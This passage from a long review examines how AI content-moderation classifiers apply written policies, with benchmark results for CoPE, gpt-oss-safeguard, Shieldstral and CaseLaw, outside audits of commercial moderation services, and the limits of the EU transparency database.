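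Extra words in a policy seem to help when they carry information. The wordy policy did badly, but adding facts and examples raised accuracy on average, though not equally in every category. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives similar advice for the company's own policy-reading classifier. It recommends headings, definitions, criteria for violating and safe content, and examples close to the boundary, and it warns against words such as "generally" and "usually". According to early tests, the best length is 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the model can handle about 10,000. A policy with long lists of attacks and exceptions, like Meta's on hate, would need cutting or splitting to fit that length.

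A model may also understand a rule but fail to apply it because the rule conflicts with what it learned in training. *SGM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a rule against pork, such as a Muslim or Jewish user might want. Language models often rated a lasagne recipe containing pork as highly compliant, because most people see nothing wrong with pork in a lasagne. Unusual rules are therefore a better test of whether a model uses the policy than ordinary ones, because a model can get most verdicts right under a typical ban on hate speech without reading the policy.

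When such a system makes a mistake, it can be hard to tell whether the policy text or the model caused it. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several wordings before deployment and keeping a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. They also worry that platforms will start to favour rules that models handle easily over rules that suit their users.

### Training a model on contradictory policies

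Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to solve the pork problem through the way they trained CoPE, the classifier that Karg used to compare platforms' hate speech rules. They began with one fairly moderate policy for each of seven topics, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. They then wrote four more versions of each policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some topics they also made three to five small variations of each version, for example by removing one protected group. That produced about 15 to 25 policies per topic.

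Each post in the training data was labelled under all of a topic's policies. A training example consisted of a policy, a post and the correct label, and the model had to answer 1 for a violation or 0 for none. "Veterans are parasites" might appear once with the answer 1 and again with the answer 0, under policies that differ only in whether they list veterans. A model that relied only on general ideas about hate speech would get one of the two wrong, so the model has to use the policy's text.

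This works only if the policies are clear. If a rule is vague, its labels depend on who applied it, and the model again does better by predicting what people usually find offensive. The researchers therefore wrote a second version of each policy in different words and revised the policy until SafetyKit, a labelling tool built on GPT-4, gave nearly the same labels under both versions, with an F1 above 0.9.

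The researchers also excluded any rule that required the reader to infer the author's intention or check whether a claim was true. This made the labels cleaner but omitted some of the hardest parts of real policies. For example, CoPE was not trained to apply a rule that lets people quote a slur only to condemn it, except on posts that make that purpose explicit.

The first version, CoPE-A, has 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about 1% of the size of the largest models at the time. Its F1 scores were good:

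| Test set | CoPE-A | GPT-4o | Best fixed-category model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, company's own set | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Toxic speech, company's own set | 90% | 75% | Not published |
| Sexual content, company's own set | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Self-harm, company's own set | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| Harassment, company's own set | 73% | 30% | 52% |

Zentropi built both the model and most of these test sets. The test posts and policies were not in the training data, so CoPE-A could not have memorised the answers. But the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, and a model trained on such labels would also learn the habits of SafetyKit and the people who corrected it. On Ethos, which outsiders made, CoPE-A's lead over GPT-4o disappeared and Llama Guard 3 came within a point. For an ordinary definition of hate speech, a fixed-category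 classifier may be good enough.

Harassment was CoPE-A's weakest topic, and Chakrabarti and colleagues couldn't tell whether the labels were inconsistent or the task was just hard. GPT-4o's F1 score on harassment was 30% because it found only 17% of the violations, although every post it flagged was a violation.

In May 2026 Zentropi released CoPE-B, the successor to CoPE-A, and tested both against newer models on relabelled data. CoPE-A's F1 for hate speech was 81%, ten points lower than in the original paper. The model was the same, so the drop comes from changes to the test, probably the new labels. CoPE-B reached 87% and GPT-5.4 91%.

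CoPE-B averaged 81% over the seven topics and GPT-5.4 averaged 78%. The whole difference comes from toxic speech, and without that topic both average 81%. The original paper defined toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the same conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation on this topic, but only 41% of its flags were correct. It may have applied a broader, more familiar idea of toxicity instead of the written definition. If so, CoPE-B did better at the skill it was trained for, which is following the policy as written. The labels could also reflect an interpretation that CoPE-B had learned and GPT-5.4 did not have access to. To find out, someone outside the company would have to relabel those posts from the policy text.

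CoPE-B did worse than its predecessor on sexual content, with an F1 of 81% compared with 95%. Zentropi suggests writing a policy that better matches the user's own labelled examples. This is sensible if the new policy is less ambiguous, but if it only uses phrases that happen to work for one model, the platform will have to rewrite it after the next release. Zentropi already tells users who upgrade to recalibrate their thresholds and rework their policies.

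### One policy at a time or all at once

Platforms have many rules, and a classifier can check them separately or together. CoPE-B gives one yes-or-no answer per call, and Zentropi says asking it to apply several labels at once won't work. Shieldstral, a small open model that Mistral announced in *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026), also answers one question at a time, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" To apply Bluesky's policy with Shieldstral, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* had to call it ten times per post, once for each harm label.

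Putting all the rules in one prompt takes less compute but tends to reduce accuracy. Fatehkia and colleagues had language models rate responses against 17 rules, first one at a time and then together. Judging the rules together lowered AUC, which measures ranking, from 0.84 to 0.71 for Llama 3 70B and from 0.91 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 72B. A much smaller filter trained on the 17 rules had an AUC of 0.99 when judging them together. However, the filter had an advantage because its training data came from the same automated process as the test, and the language models are now old.

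In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They take one or more policies as input, reason about them before answering, and can name the rule that a post breaks. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

The main result in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) looks poor. The larger model was right only 46.3% of the time. But the test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right verdict under every one. If a model is right with probability *p* under each of *n* policies, and its errors are independent, the chance that all its verdicts are right is

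*p*ⁿ

If a classifier is 90% accurate on each of seven policies and its errors are independent, it gets all seven verdicts right on 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, or 48%, of posts. So 46.3% might describe quite a good classifier. The figure is nearly impossible to interpret on its own, though, because the report doesn't state the number of policies. It would mean about 77% accuracy per policy with three policies, 90% with seven and 96% with twenty. The true accuracy per policy is probably somewhat lower than these estimates, because errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that misreads a post may get several verdicts wrong together.

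The same model had an F1 of 82.9% on a public moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022. F1 doesn't require every verdict on a post to be right, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

Comparing different models on the same test is more useful:

| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
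| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner, internal | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Policy training added 14 points on the multi-policy test and less than 3 on each of the public sets. One explanation is that the public sets contain familiar harms that a general model already recognises. Another is that the multi-policy test was internal, so its policies or labels may have resembled the training data. The 20b model did almost as well as the one six times its size, and it costs less to run. In Zentropi's comparison, the 20b model averaged an F1 of 75%, six points below CoPE-B.

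OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced more policies for these models, covering teenagers' use of AI. The policies are already written as prompts, so a developer can adopt one without training anything.

With Shieldstral, the developer describes the context, defines unsafe content, asks a yes-or-no question and gets back the probability of "yes". Exceptions can go in the written policy, while the threshold sets how high that probability must be before the model flags a post. Like CoPE's, its training discourages guessing. Mistral took pairs of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one policy but not the other. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Shieldstral* that a small model trained this way can match or beat much larger fixed-category models. Shieldstral also accepts images,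 for which *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) offers a separate benchmark.

### When labelled data still wins

OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. The company's user guide goes further and says that traditional classifiers trained on thousands of examples will "likely perform better" on a task. Neither document gives numbers for this comparison, but it makes sense that labels can teach distinctions that are hard to put into words. A platform with a stable rule, many violations and money for labelling should probably train a classifier, while a policy-reading model is better suited to a new rule with few examples.

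ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, notes that reasoning models can produce hundreds of tokens for each decision, which makes them slow or expensive to run on every post. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first, which let most content pass and send the reasoning model anything that might be relevant. These classifiers favour recall over precision, because the reasoning model can correct a false alarm but cannot catch a post that it never receives.

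This arrangement can undo part of the benefit of an editable policy. Suppose a platform adds veterans to its list of protected groups. The platform can change the prompt in a minute, but a first classifier trained on the old list may not pass attacks against veterans on to the reasoning model, and the new rule would then have little effect. A test of the reasoning model alone would miss this. Narrowing a rule is easier, because the posts the platform now wants to allow still reach the second stage.

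### Deciding by past cases

A platform can also store its policy as a collection of decided cases. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built such a system, CaseLaw, for Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. It reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap summarises the post's main claim and topic and copies out the phrases most likely to matter.
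2. Another model turns this summary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of those cases votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the new post. The label with the most votes wins.

Each case has its own similarity threshold, and a case in which the harm is only implied needs a closer match before its label counts in the vote. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. The platform changes the policy by relabelling cases, without changing the models. Relabelling can also create exceptions. If the library contains posts in which people report slurs used against them, relabelling those posts as "safe" will protect similar new posts from being flagged without changing how attacks are classified.

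The researchers collected 50,000 RedNote posts about hostility between men and women and set aside 5,000 for testing. Expert moderators had given each post one of four risk levels. A revised policy with new exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%. The table shows averages over the four levels.

| System | Precision and recall, old policy | Precision and recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
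| CaseLaw | 84.6% and 83.9% | 82.9% and 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained model that also receives similar cases | 79.5% and 78.6% | 66.0% and 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% and 76.6% | 65.1% and 65.6% |

The drop in the last row is about what one would expect from a model that never learned the new policy. If a model is right 77% of the time and keeps its old answers after 20% of the labels change, its accuracy falls to roughly 62–66%. CaseLaw, however, had the new labels for its library, perhaps 8,000 of them if the changes were spread evenly. The paper calls CaseLaw "training-free", and the update did not require training, but it did require thousands of new decisions. A fairer comparison would retrain the fine-tuned model on the same new labels and report the cost of each method.

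The experiment also does not show that cases work better than written policies, because the baseline that received only the policy text was Qwen3.5, an ordinary language model not trained to read policies. Its precision and recall were only about 50% even before the change. The comparison did not include CoPE-B or gpt-oss-safeguard. Xiaohongshu built both the system and the main benchmark, although CaseLaw also led on CoPro, a public set of unsafe prompts and safe rewrites, with precision and recall of about 90%, compared with 85% for Class-RAG.

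CaseLaw seems consistent. With NoteCap as the summariser, the five nearest cases for every post were the same in all five runs. With GPT-6.1-sol, they changed for 7.6% of unsafe posts and 11.6% of safe ones. Moderators can also look up the cases used to reach a verdict and the reasons recorded for them, which should make the verdict easier to dispute.

Lu and colleagues warn, however, that the library's coverage and balance affect the results. A label that is much more common than the others can win votes just because it has more cases, and near-identical cases can repeat a single labelling mistake. The library may also have no cases of a new kind of exception, whereas a written policy can describe it before anyone has posted an example.

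Past cases are especially useful where the rules are unwritten. The moderators of r/gifs, for example, could build a library from the thank-you notes they have removed. But a classifier that relies on such a library will also repeat the moderators' mistakes. If moderators have wrongly removed reclaimed slurs for years, the classifier will keep removing them until someone relabels the cases.

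## What audits of deployed moderation systems have found

Many of the published test results for moderation classifiers come from the companies that built them. Audits provide an outside check, but auditors usually can't see a system's training data or internal workings, so they have to rely on its outputs.

### How an outside audit works

An auditor sends chosen text to a system and records the score or verdict. If people have already labelled the text, the auditor can count how often the system and the labels differ. The resulting error rates apply only to the policy the labellers had in mind.

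Other comparisons need no labels. An auditor can change one word in a sentence and compare the scores of the two versions. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs such as "Being Jewish is fun" and "Being Christian is fun". Averaged over five moderation services, the first sentence scored 0.40 for toxicity and the second 0.36. An auditor can also send the same sentence several times to one system, or to several systems, and see whether the answers match, though a mismatch between systems doesn't show which is right.

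The auditor also has to test the version that people use. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, through both the public websites and the developer interfaces. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the website's answer as more restricted in 18% of cases for each chatbot, and the developer version's as more restricted in 9% of cases for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. Human judges rated the website's answer as more restricted in 6 cases and the developer version's in 4 for Gemini, and in 3 and 1 for ChatGPT. These gaps are much smaller and could easily be chance. The study tested chatbots rather than classifiers, but auditors of classifiers face the same problem. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell whether such a gap comes from a deliberate policy or a technical constraint.

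### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five services for developers that score text in fixed categories: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective.

The text came from four public datasets. Civil Comments has long comments, and HateXplain has short posts with mostly explicit hate. The other two, SBIC and ToxiGen, focus on implicit hate, which avoids slurs and threats. ToxiGen, much of which is machine-written, includes a sentence claiming that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin.

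Each cell in the table shows the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that the service flagged), followed by the false negative rate (the share of hateful texts that it missed).

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
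| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 54% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The paper reports a 33% false negative rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but the accuracy it reports for the same test implies a rate of about 54%, which is the figure in the table.

Most of the services missed more than half of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, partly because of their thresholds. Perspective missed 75%, but its AUC was 83%, so it usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones. It also flagged only 1% of the harmless sentences, so a lower threshold could catch more hateful sentences while still flagging relatively few harmless ones.

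The paper reports few error rates for individual groups. The most worrying is for Google's service, which wrongly flagged up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences about Jewish or disabled people. Of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it flagged 385.

The choice of categories may explain this better than prejudice in the model does. Google's service scores topics as well as harms, and the paper lists "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Legal" among its categories. The auditors chose the categories that best fitted each dataset and took the highest score. If they included the topic categories, the service would have flagged a harmless sentence about Jews for being about religion, and one about disability for being about health.

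Two other results fit this explanation. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives include "tax", "weapon", "hindu" and "mormon". Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made no large difference to Google's scores, which the researchers found hard to reconcile with its high false positive rates. This makes sense if both words count as religion. A developer who used every category would still remove those harmless sentences, but could avoid this by ignoring the topic scores.

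The paper uses AUC for its other comparisons between groups, and the results vary by dataset. In Civil Comments, OpenAI's endpoint did worst on LGBTQ-related text, with an AUC of 72%, but in HateXplain it did best on such text, with an AUC of 95%. The paper's claim that services moderate LGBTQ-related content less accurately is therefore too broad.

### Identity words, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

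The experiment with swapped words gives better evidence of bias. Hartmann and colleagues swapped 34 pairs of terms, such as "gay" and "straight", in about 35,000 sentence pairs. LGBTQ terms raised the scores on average for every service. The word "gay" raised them by 0.24 and "LGBTQ+" by 0.05. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than the matching terms for white people. OpenAI's endpoint seemed the least biased overall.

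The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a mistake by hiding words and measuring how the score changed. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed strongly to false positives, while "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to missed hate. They analyzed only the services' mistakes, so the results don't show how much the same words contributed to correct verdicts.

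Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 missed items and sorted them by type:

| Type of mistake | Share of each service's mistakes |
|---|---|
| Harmless: neutral mention of a group | 6–27% of false positives |
| Harmless: description of a hateful topic | 9–35% of false positives |
| Harmless: counterspeech | 6–9% of false positives |
| Harmless: reclaimed slur | 0–10% of false positives |
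| Hateful: implicit | 19–28% of misses |
| Hateful: unusual name for the target group | 8–15% of misses |

Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's false positives and none of Google's or Perspective's. These shares depend on how many posts with reclaimed slurs the datasets contain, so they don't show that Google and Perspective handle such posts well. To measure how often a service wrongly flags counterspeech, an auditor would need a dataset containing only counterspeech, like the one Gligorić and colleagues used to study the confusion of use and mention.

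The two readers also disagreed with some of the labels. They considered 10% of OpenAI's "false positives" hateful and were unsure about another 13%. They considered 12% of its "misses" harmless and were unsure about another 18%. So 23% of the "false positives" and 30% of the "misses" may not be mistakes.

The tests ran between March and August 2024. The researchers repeated the main comparison and the word swaps after about three months and got consistent results. But the OpenAI model they tested dated from March 2023 and Google's from August 2023, so the error rates are a poor guide to the companies' current models.

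### Identical sentences, different scores

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on over 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems were Perspective, the moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

The researchers built the hostile sentences from parts. Each began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a phrase such as "are criminals" or "are a plague on society". Most ended with an incitement, ranging from vague calls for action to calls for extermination. Because every group appeared with the same phrases, they could compare groups and systems directly.

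The average score for these sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. The table shows the averages for two groups:

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
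| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's endpoint has by far the largest gap between the two columns. Its hate category covers religion but not political views, so OpenAI probably intended attacks on "woke people" to score lower. Policy differences could also explain why scores varied more for groups defined by education, class or interests, which only some hate speech policies protect, than for groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation, which most policies protect.

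The 125 groups include Nazis, racists and members of the Ku Klux Klan. The dataset counts "All Nazis are evil" as hate speech, but many people would be happy for a moderation system not to classify it that way.

The scores also measure different things. The general language models rated hatefulness from 1 to 10, while the endpoints returned their confidence that a text broke a rule. Two systems can score the same sentence 0.5 and 0.9 and still both flag it or both leave it up.

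Fasching and Lelkes therefore also estimated each system's threshold, the score at which it becomes more likely than not to flag a sentence, by fitting a curve to its scores and verdicts. They left out Perspective, which gives no verdicts. For the endpoints, the threshold was the same for every group, at about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral. Mistral's higher threshold doesn't make it more lenient, because its scores are also much higher.

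For the general language models, the score at which they flagged a sentence varied with the group it was about. Mistral Large flagged sentences about Christians from a score of about 0.4 and sentences about Asians from about 0.5. Claude and GPT-4o flagged almost every sentence with certain slurs, whatever score they gave it. The researchers see a possible bias in these differences. A simpler explanation for the slur results is that the models apply a rule against the word itself, regardless of how hateful the rest of the sentence is.

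### Slurs in positive sentences

The same study included sentences that praise a group while calling it by a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to almost 1, while the averages for OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.02 to 0.14.

Whether Claude or OpenAI classified such sentences correctly depends on whether the policy bans every slur or only slurs used to attack. Fasching and Lelkes treat the sentences as implicit hate speech, which would make Claude right and OpenAI wrong, but they didn't specify a policy for the systems to apply. Their main experiment asked the language models to rate each text "for hate speech" and gave no definition.

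Positive sentences without slurs raise a similar problem. Most systems gave them average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. The paper calls these averages false positive rates, but a system with an average score of 0.1 doesn't necessarily flag 10% of sentences and might flag none.

Some of the high scores were also reasonable. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. Mistral's high score is correct under a policy that forbids praising hate groups. Perspective gave 0.60 to positive sentences about "stupid people", which is reasonable because calling people stupid is an insult even when the rest of the sentence praises them.

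### Equally accurate models that disagree

Systems can also disagree because of chance differences in training. Training a classifier involves random steps, such as shuffling the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these steps, so changing it produces a slightly different model.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues trained the same language model on the same labelled data 40 times, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a public toxicity classifier. Across four public datasets, 34% of the items received conflicting classifications from the 35 models. Any two models differed on 8.3% of the items on average. In a second experiment with 16 versions of another model, these figures were 24% and 6.9%.

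The 34% figure depends on how many models the researchers trained, because each extra model can add conflicts. The 8.3% figure is closer to the share of verdicts on similar text that would change if a platform retrained its classifier with a new seed.

The two figures together also show how lopsided the typical conflict was. If a share *q* of the models calls an item toxic, a randomly chosen pair disagrees about it with probability

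2*q*(1 − *q*)

On the contested items, pairs of models disagreed 8.3 / 34.2 = 24% of the time, which corresponds to a split of about 14% to 86%, or roughly 5 models against 30. For most contested posts, then, the verdict was fairly predictable and a few models were outliers. Gomez and colleagues compare the models to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, but a fair coin would have split the models about evenly.

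Still, the effect is real, and it wasn't limited to difficult cases, since the models sometimes disagreed about texts on which all the human annotators had agreed. The rate also varied by the group attacked, with at least two models conflicting on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of those attacking women or men.

These were the researchers' own models, and several of the test sets contain text chosen or written to be hard to classify. The share of affected posts on a real platform would probably be much lower, since most posts are plainly harmless. A deployed classifier also keeps the same seed until the company retrains it, so users would see some verdicts change after an update rather than from day to day.

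### When disagreement means that a system is wrong

If two systems apply the same policy and that policy settles the case, at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share *d* of posts, their average error rate is therefore at least *d*/2. For the models that differed only in their seeds, the average error rate is at least 4%.

The true error rate can be much higher than the rate of disagreement, because systems can share mistakes. The public classifier that Gomez and colleagues used for comparison was right on only 58% of DynaHate, one of the difficult datasets. If two of the retrained models were about as accurate and disagreed on 8% of the items, both would be wrong on about 38%, and auditors who looked only for disagreement would miss most of the errors.

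When two moderation systems apply different policies, they can disagree about a post and both be right, so their disagreements don't establish a minimum number of errors. Different thresholds can have a similar effect. If one system flags 30% of posts and another flags 20%, they must disagree on at least 10% of posts, even if they rank every post in the same order.

An audit can separate these causes by removing them one at a time. Here is an invented example with two systems and 1,000 posts:

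| Step | Posts in dispute | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Run both systems as sold | 140 | Nothing |
| Give both the same written policy | 90 | Differences between their rules |
| Adjust the thresholds until both flag the same number | 50 | Differences in strictness |
| Run both several times and set aside posts where either changes its answer | 35 | Random variation between runs |

People then read the last 35 posts against the policy. One system will have misjudged some of them, and others will show that the policy is unclear. The auditor should also keep the results from before the thresholds changed, because if both systems had the same policy and one flagged twice as many posts, that system may be too strict.

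For fixed-category classifiers, the auditor can use only posts that all the published definitions classify the same way, such as calls to kill members of a religion. A system that allows such calls has probably made a mistake.

None of the three studies took all of these steps:

| Study | Same policy for all? | Flag rates matched? | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | No | No, but AUC doesn't depend on the threshold | Yes, for two of three experiments |
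| Fasching and Lelkes | Only in a small side test | No | Yes, in the side test |
| Gomez and colleagues | Yes, through identical training labels | No | Yes, by retraining with new seeds |

In a side test, Fasching and Lelkes gave the four general language models 1,000 sentences with ten different prompts, some of which defined hate speech, and repeated each combination ten times. Each model gave nearly the same answers throughout, with agreement above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models still disagreed substantially with each other, so random variation can't explain much of their disagreement.

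The result is harder to interpret for policy. The models may have understood the same definitions differently, but a model whose answers hardly change with the definition may be ignoring it, unless the definitions were all much alike. A better test would use policies that require opposite verdicts on the same sentence.

The models in this study are from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. Repeating the study with current models would be easy, and the results would be more informative if every system received the same policy.

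### Does the cause matter to users?

A user whose post is removed from one forum but not another may not care whether a policy, a threshold or a random seed caused the difference. Fasching and Lelkes argue that conflicting decisions about the same content make moderation seem arbitrary and undermine its legitimacy. They want the industry to develop consistent standards and combine several models to reduce the variation.

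They are right about the harm, especially when a forum buys a classifier without first choosing a policy. If the forum switches from OpenAI's endpoint to Mistral's, it may start removing insults against "woke people" even though its written rules haven't changed, and users would have no way to predict this.

The remedy for unpredictable moderation depends on the cause. If a forum publishes its policy and explains how strictly it applies it, users can predict most decisions. They still can't predict the effect of a random seed, so the forum has to reduce that effect, for example by sending posts to a human reviewer when several versions of the model disagree. Making every system give the same verdict would also make moderation predictable, but it would impose one policy on communities that want different ones.

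Gomez and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They write that the 34% would not violate fair procedure or freedom of expression if clear and explainable differences accounted for it. They make an exception for differences between social groups, which they consider discriminatory even when explainable.

### What the EU database can and cannot show

The audits above used test sentences or public datasets. The EU's database records what platforms say they did to real posts. Platforms must submit their decisions "without undue delay", as *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains.

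*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion entries from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, covering the months around the 2024 European elections. It compared how many decisions each platform reported, what reasons the platform gave and how long after content was published it acted. The paper found no meaningful change around the elections, although several platforms had said they were taking special measures.

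On September 11, 2024, LinkedIn reported a surge of decisions against comments containing election misinformation. Users had posted the comments about 45 days earlier, and humans had made almost all the decisions. The researchers could connect this surge to the elections because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category. They couldn't do the same for most of the other surges they examined because the entries were too vague.

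The database doesn't show the reason for the lack of change elsewhere. Platforms may have done nothing new, or taken measures that don't produce an entry, such as hiring more staff. They may also have removed more election-related posts but filed them under general categories.

The database also can't show whether a decision was correct, because it leaves out the content for privacy reasons. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the category is therefore the main clue to which kind of rule a platform enforced. They cite an estimate that over 99.8% of entries rely on the platform's own terms rather than the law. To check such a decision, a researcher would need both the post and the policy. Without the posts, researchers also can't tell whether two platforms treated the same post differently.

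The categories are weak evidence too. One is a catch-all for other violations of a platform's terms, and its subcategories include nudity, age restrictions and banned goods, which overlap with more specific categories, so two platforms could remove the same picture for the same reason and report it under different categories. Tessa and colleagues found that platforms used a catch-all category for 41% of entries on average, only slightly less than the 43% in the database's first months. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn left every optional field the researchers examined empty.

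Some entries are plainly wrong. On one day in May 2024, TikTok submitted over 12,000 entries in which the decision came before the post. These were only about 0.1% of its entries for that day, but they could make up a much larger share of the data depending on how a researcher filtered it. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions and that every decision came on the day of the post. That is hard to believe, since most of its entries concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are difficult to find by hand.

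The figures on automation are also doubtful. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), earlier research found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but listed no fully automated decisions in the database. The more recent figure, that 43% of decisions across all platforms were fully automated, may be more reliable, but it also depends on how each company fills in the form. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) noted that researchers lacked outside data to check the entries against.

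Some of these limits follow from the database's purpose. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which graded 25 real entries on how well they document a decision, points out that a public database on this scale has to exclude personal data. Ranucci and colleagues recommend more mandatory fields, including one for the kind of rule the platform enforced. That would help researchers compare policies in use, but they would still need to see the posts to find mistakes. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but Ranucci and colleagues report that this access has been unreliable so far.

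## Text benchmarks that change the rule and keep the content

A classifier can do well on a benchmark that gives each post one label without using its policy. To test whether it uses the policy, a tester has to keep the post the same and change the rule. The most useful cases are flip pairs, in which two policies require opposite verdicts on the same content. "Veterans are parasites" makes a flip pair if one policy protects veterans and the other doesn't.

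### How a high average can hide the problem

A classifier that gives each post the same verdict under two policies can reach an average accuracy of up to 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the share of posts on which the policies disagree. If *d* is 10%, it can average 95% without getting both verdicts right on any flip pair. Lu and colleagues studied a Xiaohongshu revision that changed a fifth of the labels, which puts the limit at 90%.

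A high enough average does prove something. With average accuracy *A*, the number of wrong verdicts per post is 2(1 − *A*), and each wrong verdict can spoil at most one flip pair. The share of flip pairs that the classifier gets right is therefore at least

1 − 2(1 − *A*)/*d*

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 posts under two rules each, and 100 of the posts form flip pairs. At 97% average accuracy, it makes 60 mistakes in 2,000 verdicts. Even if every mistake falls on a different flip pair, it still gets 40 pairs right. At 95%, it makes 100 mistakes and could get every flip pair wrong.

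Scoring the flip pairs directly is simpler. A pair counts as correct only if both verdicts are right, as in the Policy Shift Score that *PolicyShiftGuard* uses for images. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25% of flip pairs right. A score well below that usually means the classifier tends to give the same answer whichever policy it receives.

### Rules built from an action and a target

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested each of over 20 language models on the same 2,000 English texts, under four sets of rules for imaginary platforms. Each rule forbids one of five actions (insult, prejudice, hate, discrimination or immoral behaviour) aimed at one of ten targets, such as gender, religion or "general". Anything that no rule forbids is allowed. For example, calling someone "a complete clown" breaks the rules for shopping reviews but is allowed in esports chat.

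Of the 2,000 texts, 600 contain nothing that any rule could forbid. The other 1,400 contain at least one potential violation and often several. Three language models labelled the texts for each rule set, and people settled the hardest disagreements. Those three were also among the models tested, which may have raised their scores.

GPT-4.1's precision was 72% on shopping reviews and 51% on esports chat. Dong and colleagues think safety training may have caused the difference. The esports rules allow most insults, but a model that has learned to treat insults as harmful may flag them anyway.

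Precision, like F1, falls when violations become rarer, so it would also fall if the esports rules forbade less. A classifier that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 35% of allowed texts would have a precision of 72% if half the texts broke the rules and 39% if a fifth did. That drop is larger than GPT-4.1's.

The table gives rough estimates of the share of texts that break each rule set, because the paper doesn't report those shares. Each estimate adds up the counts of the labels that the rule set forbids, using only the ten most common labels in the data. The F1 scores are averages over the six models with a full published breakdown.

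| Setting | Forbidden | Matching labels | Average F1 | Gain from two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | Insults and immoral behaviour in general; hate over nationality or sexual orientation | 1,148 | 76% | 0 points |
| News livestream | Hate over nationality, sexual orientation or religion; class discrimination; immoral behaviour | 643 | 60% | 2 points |
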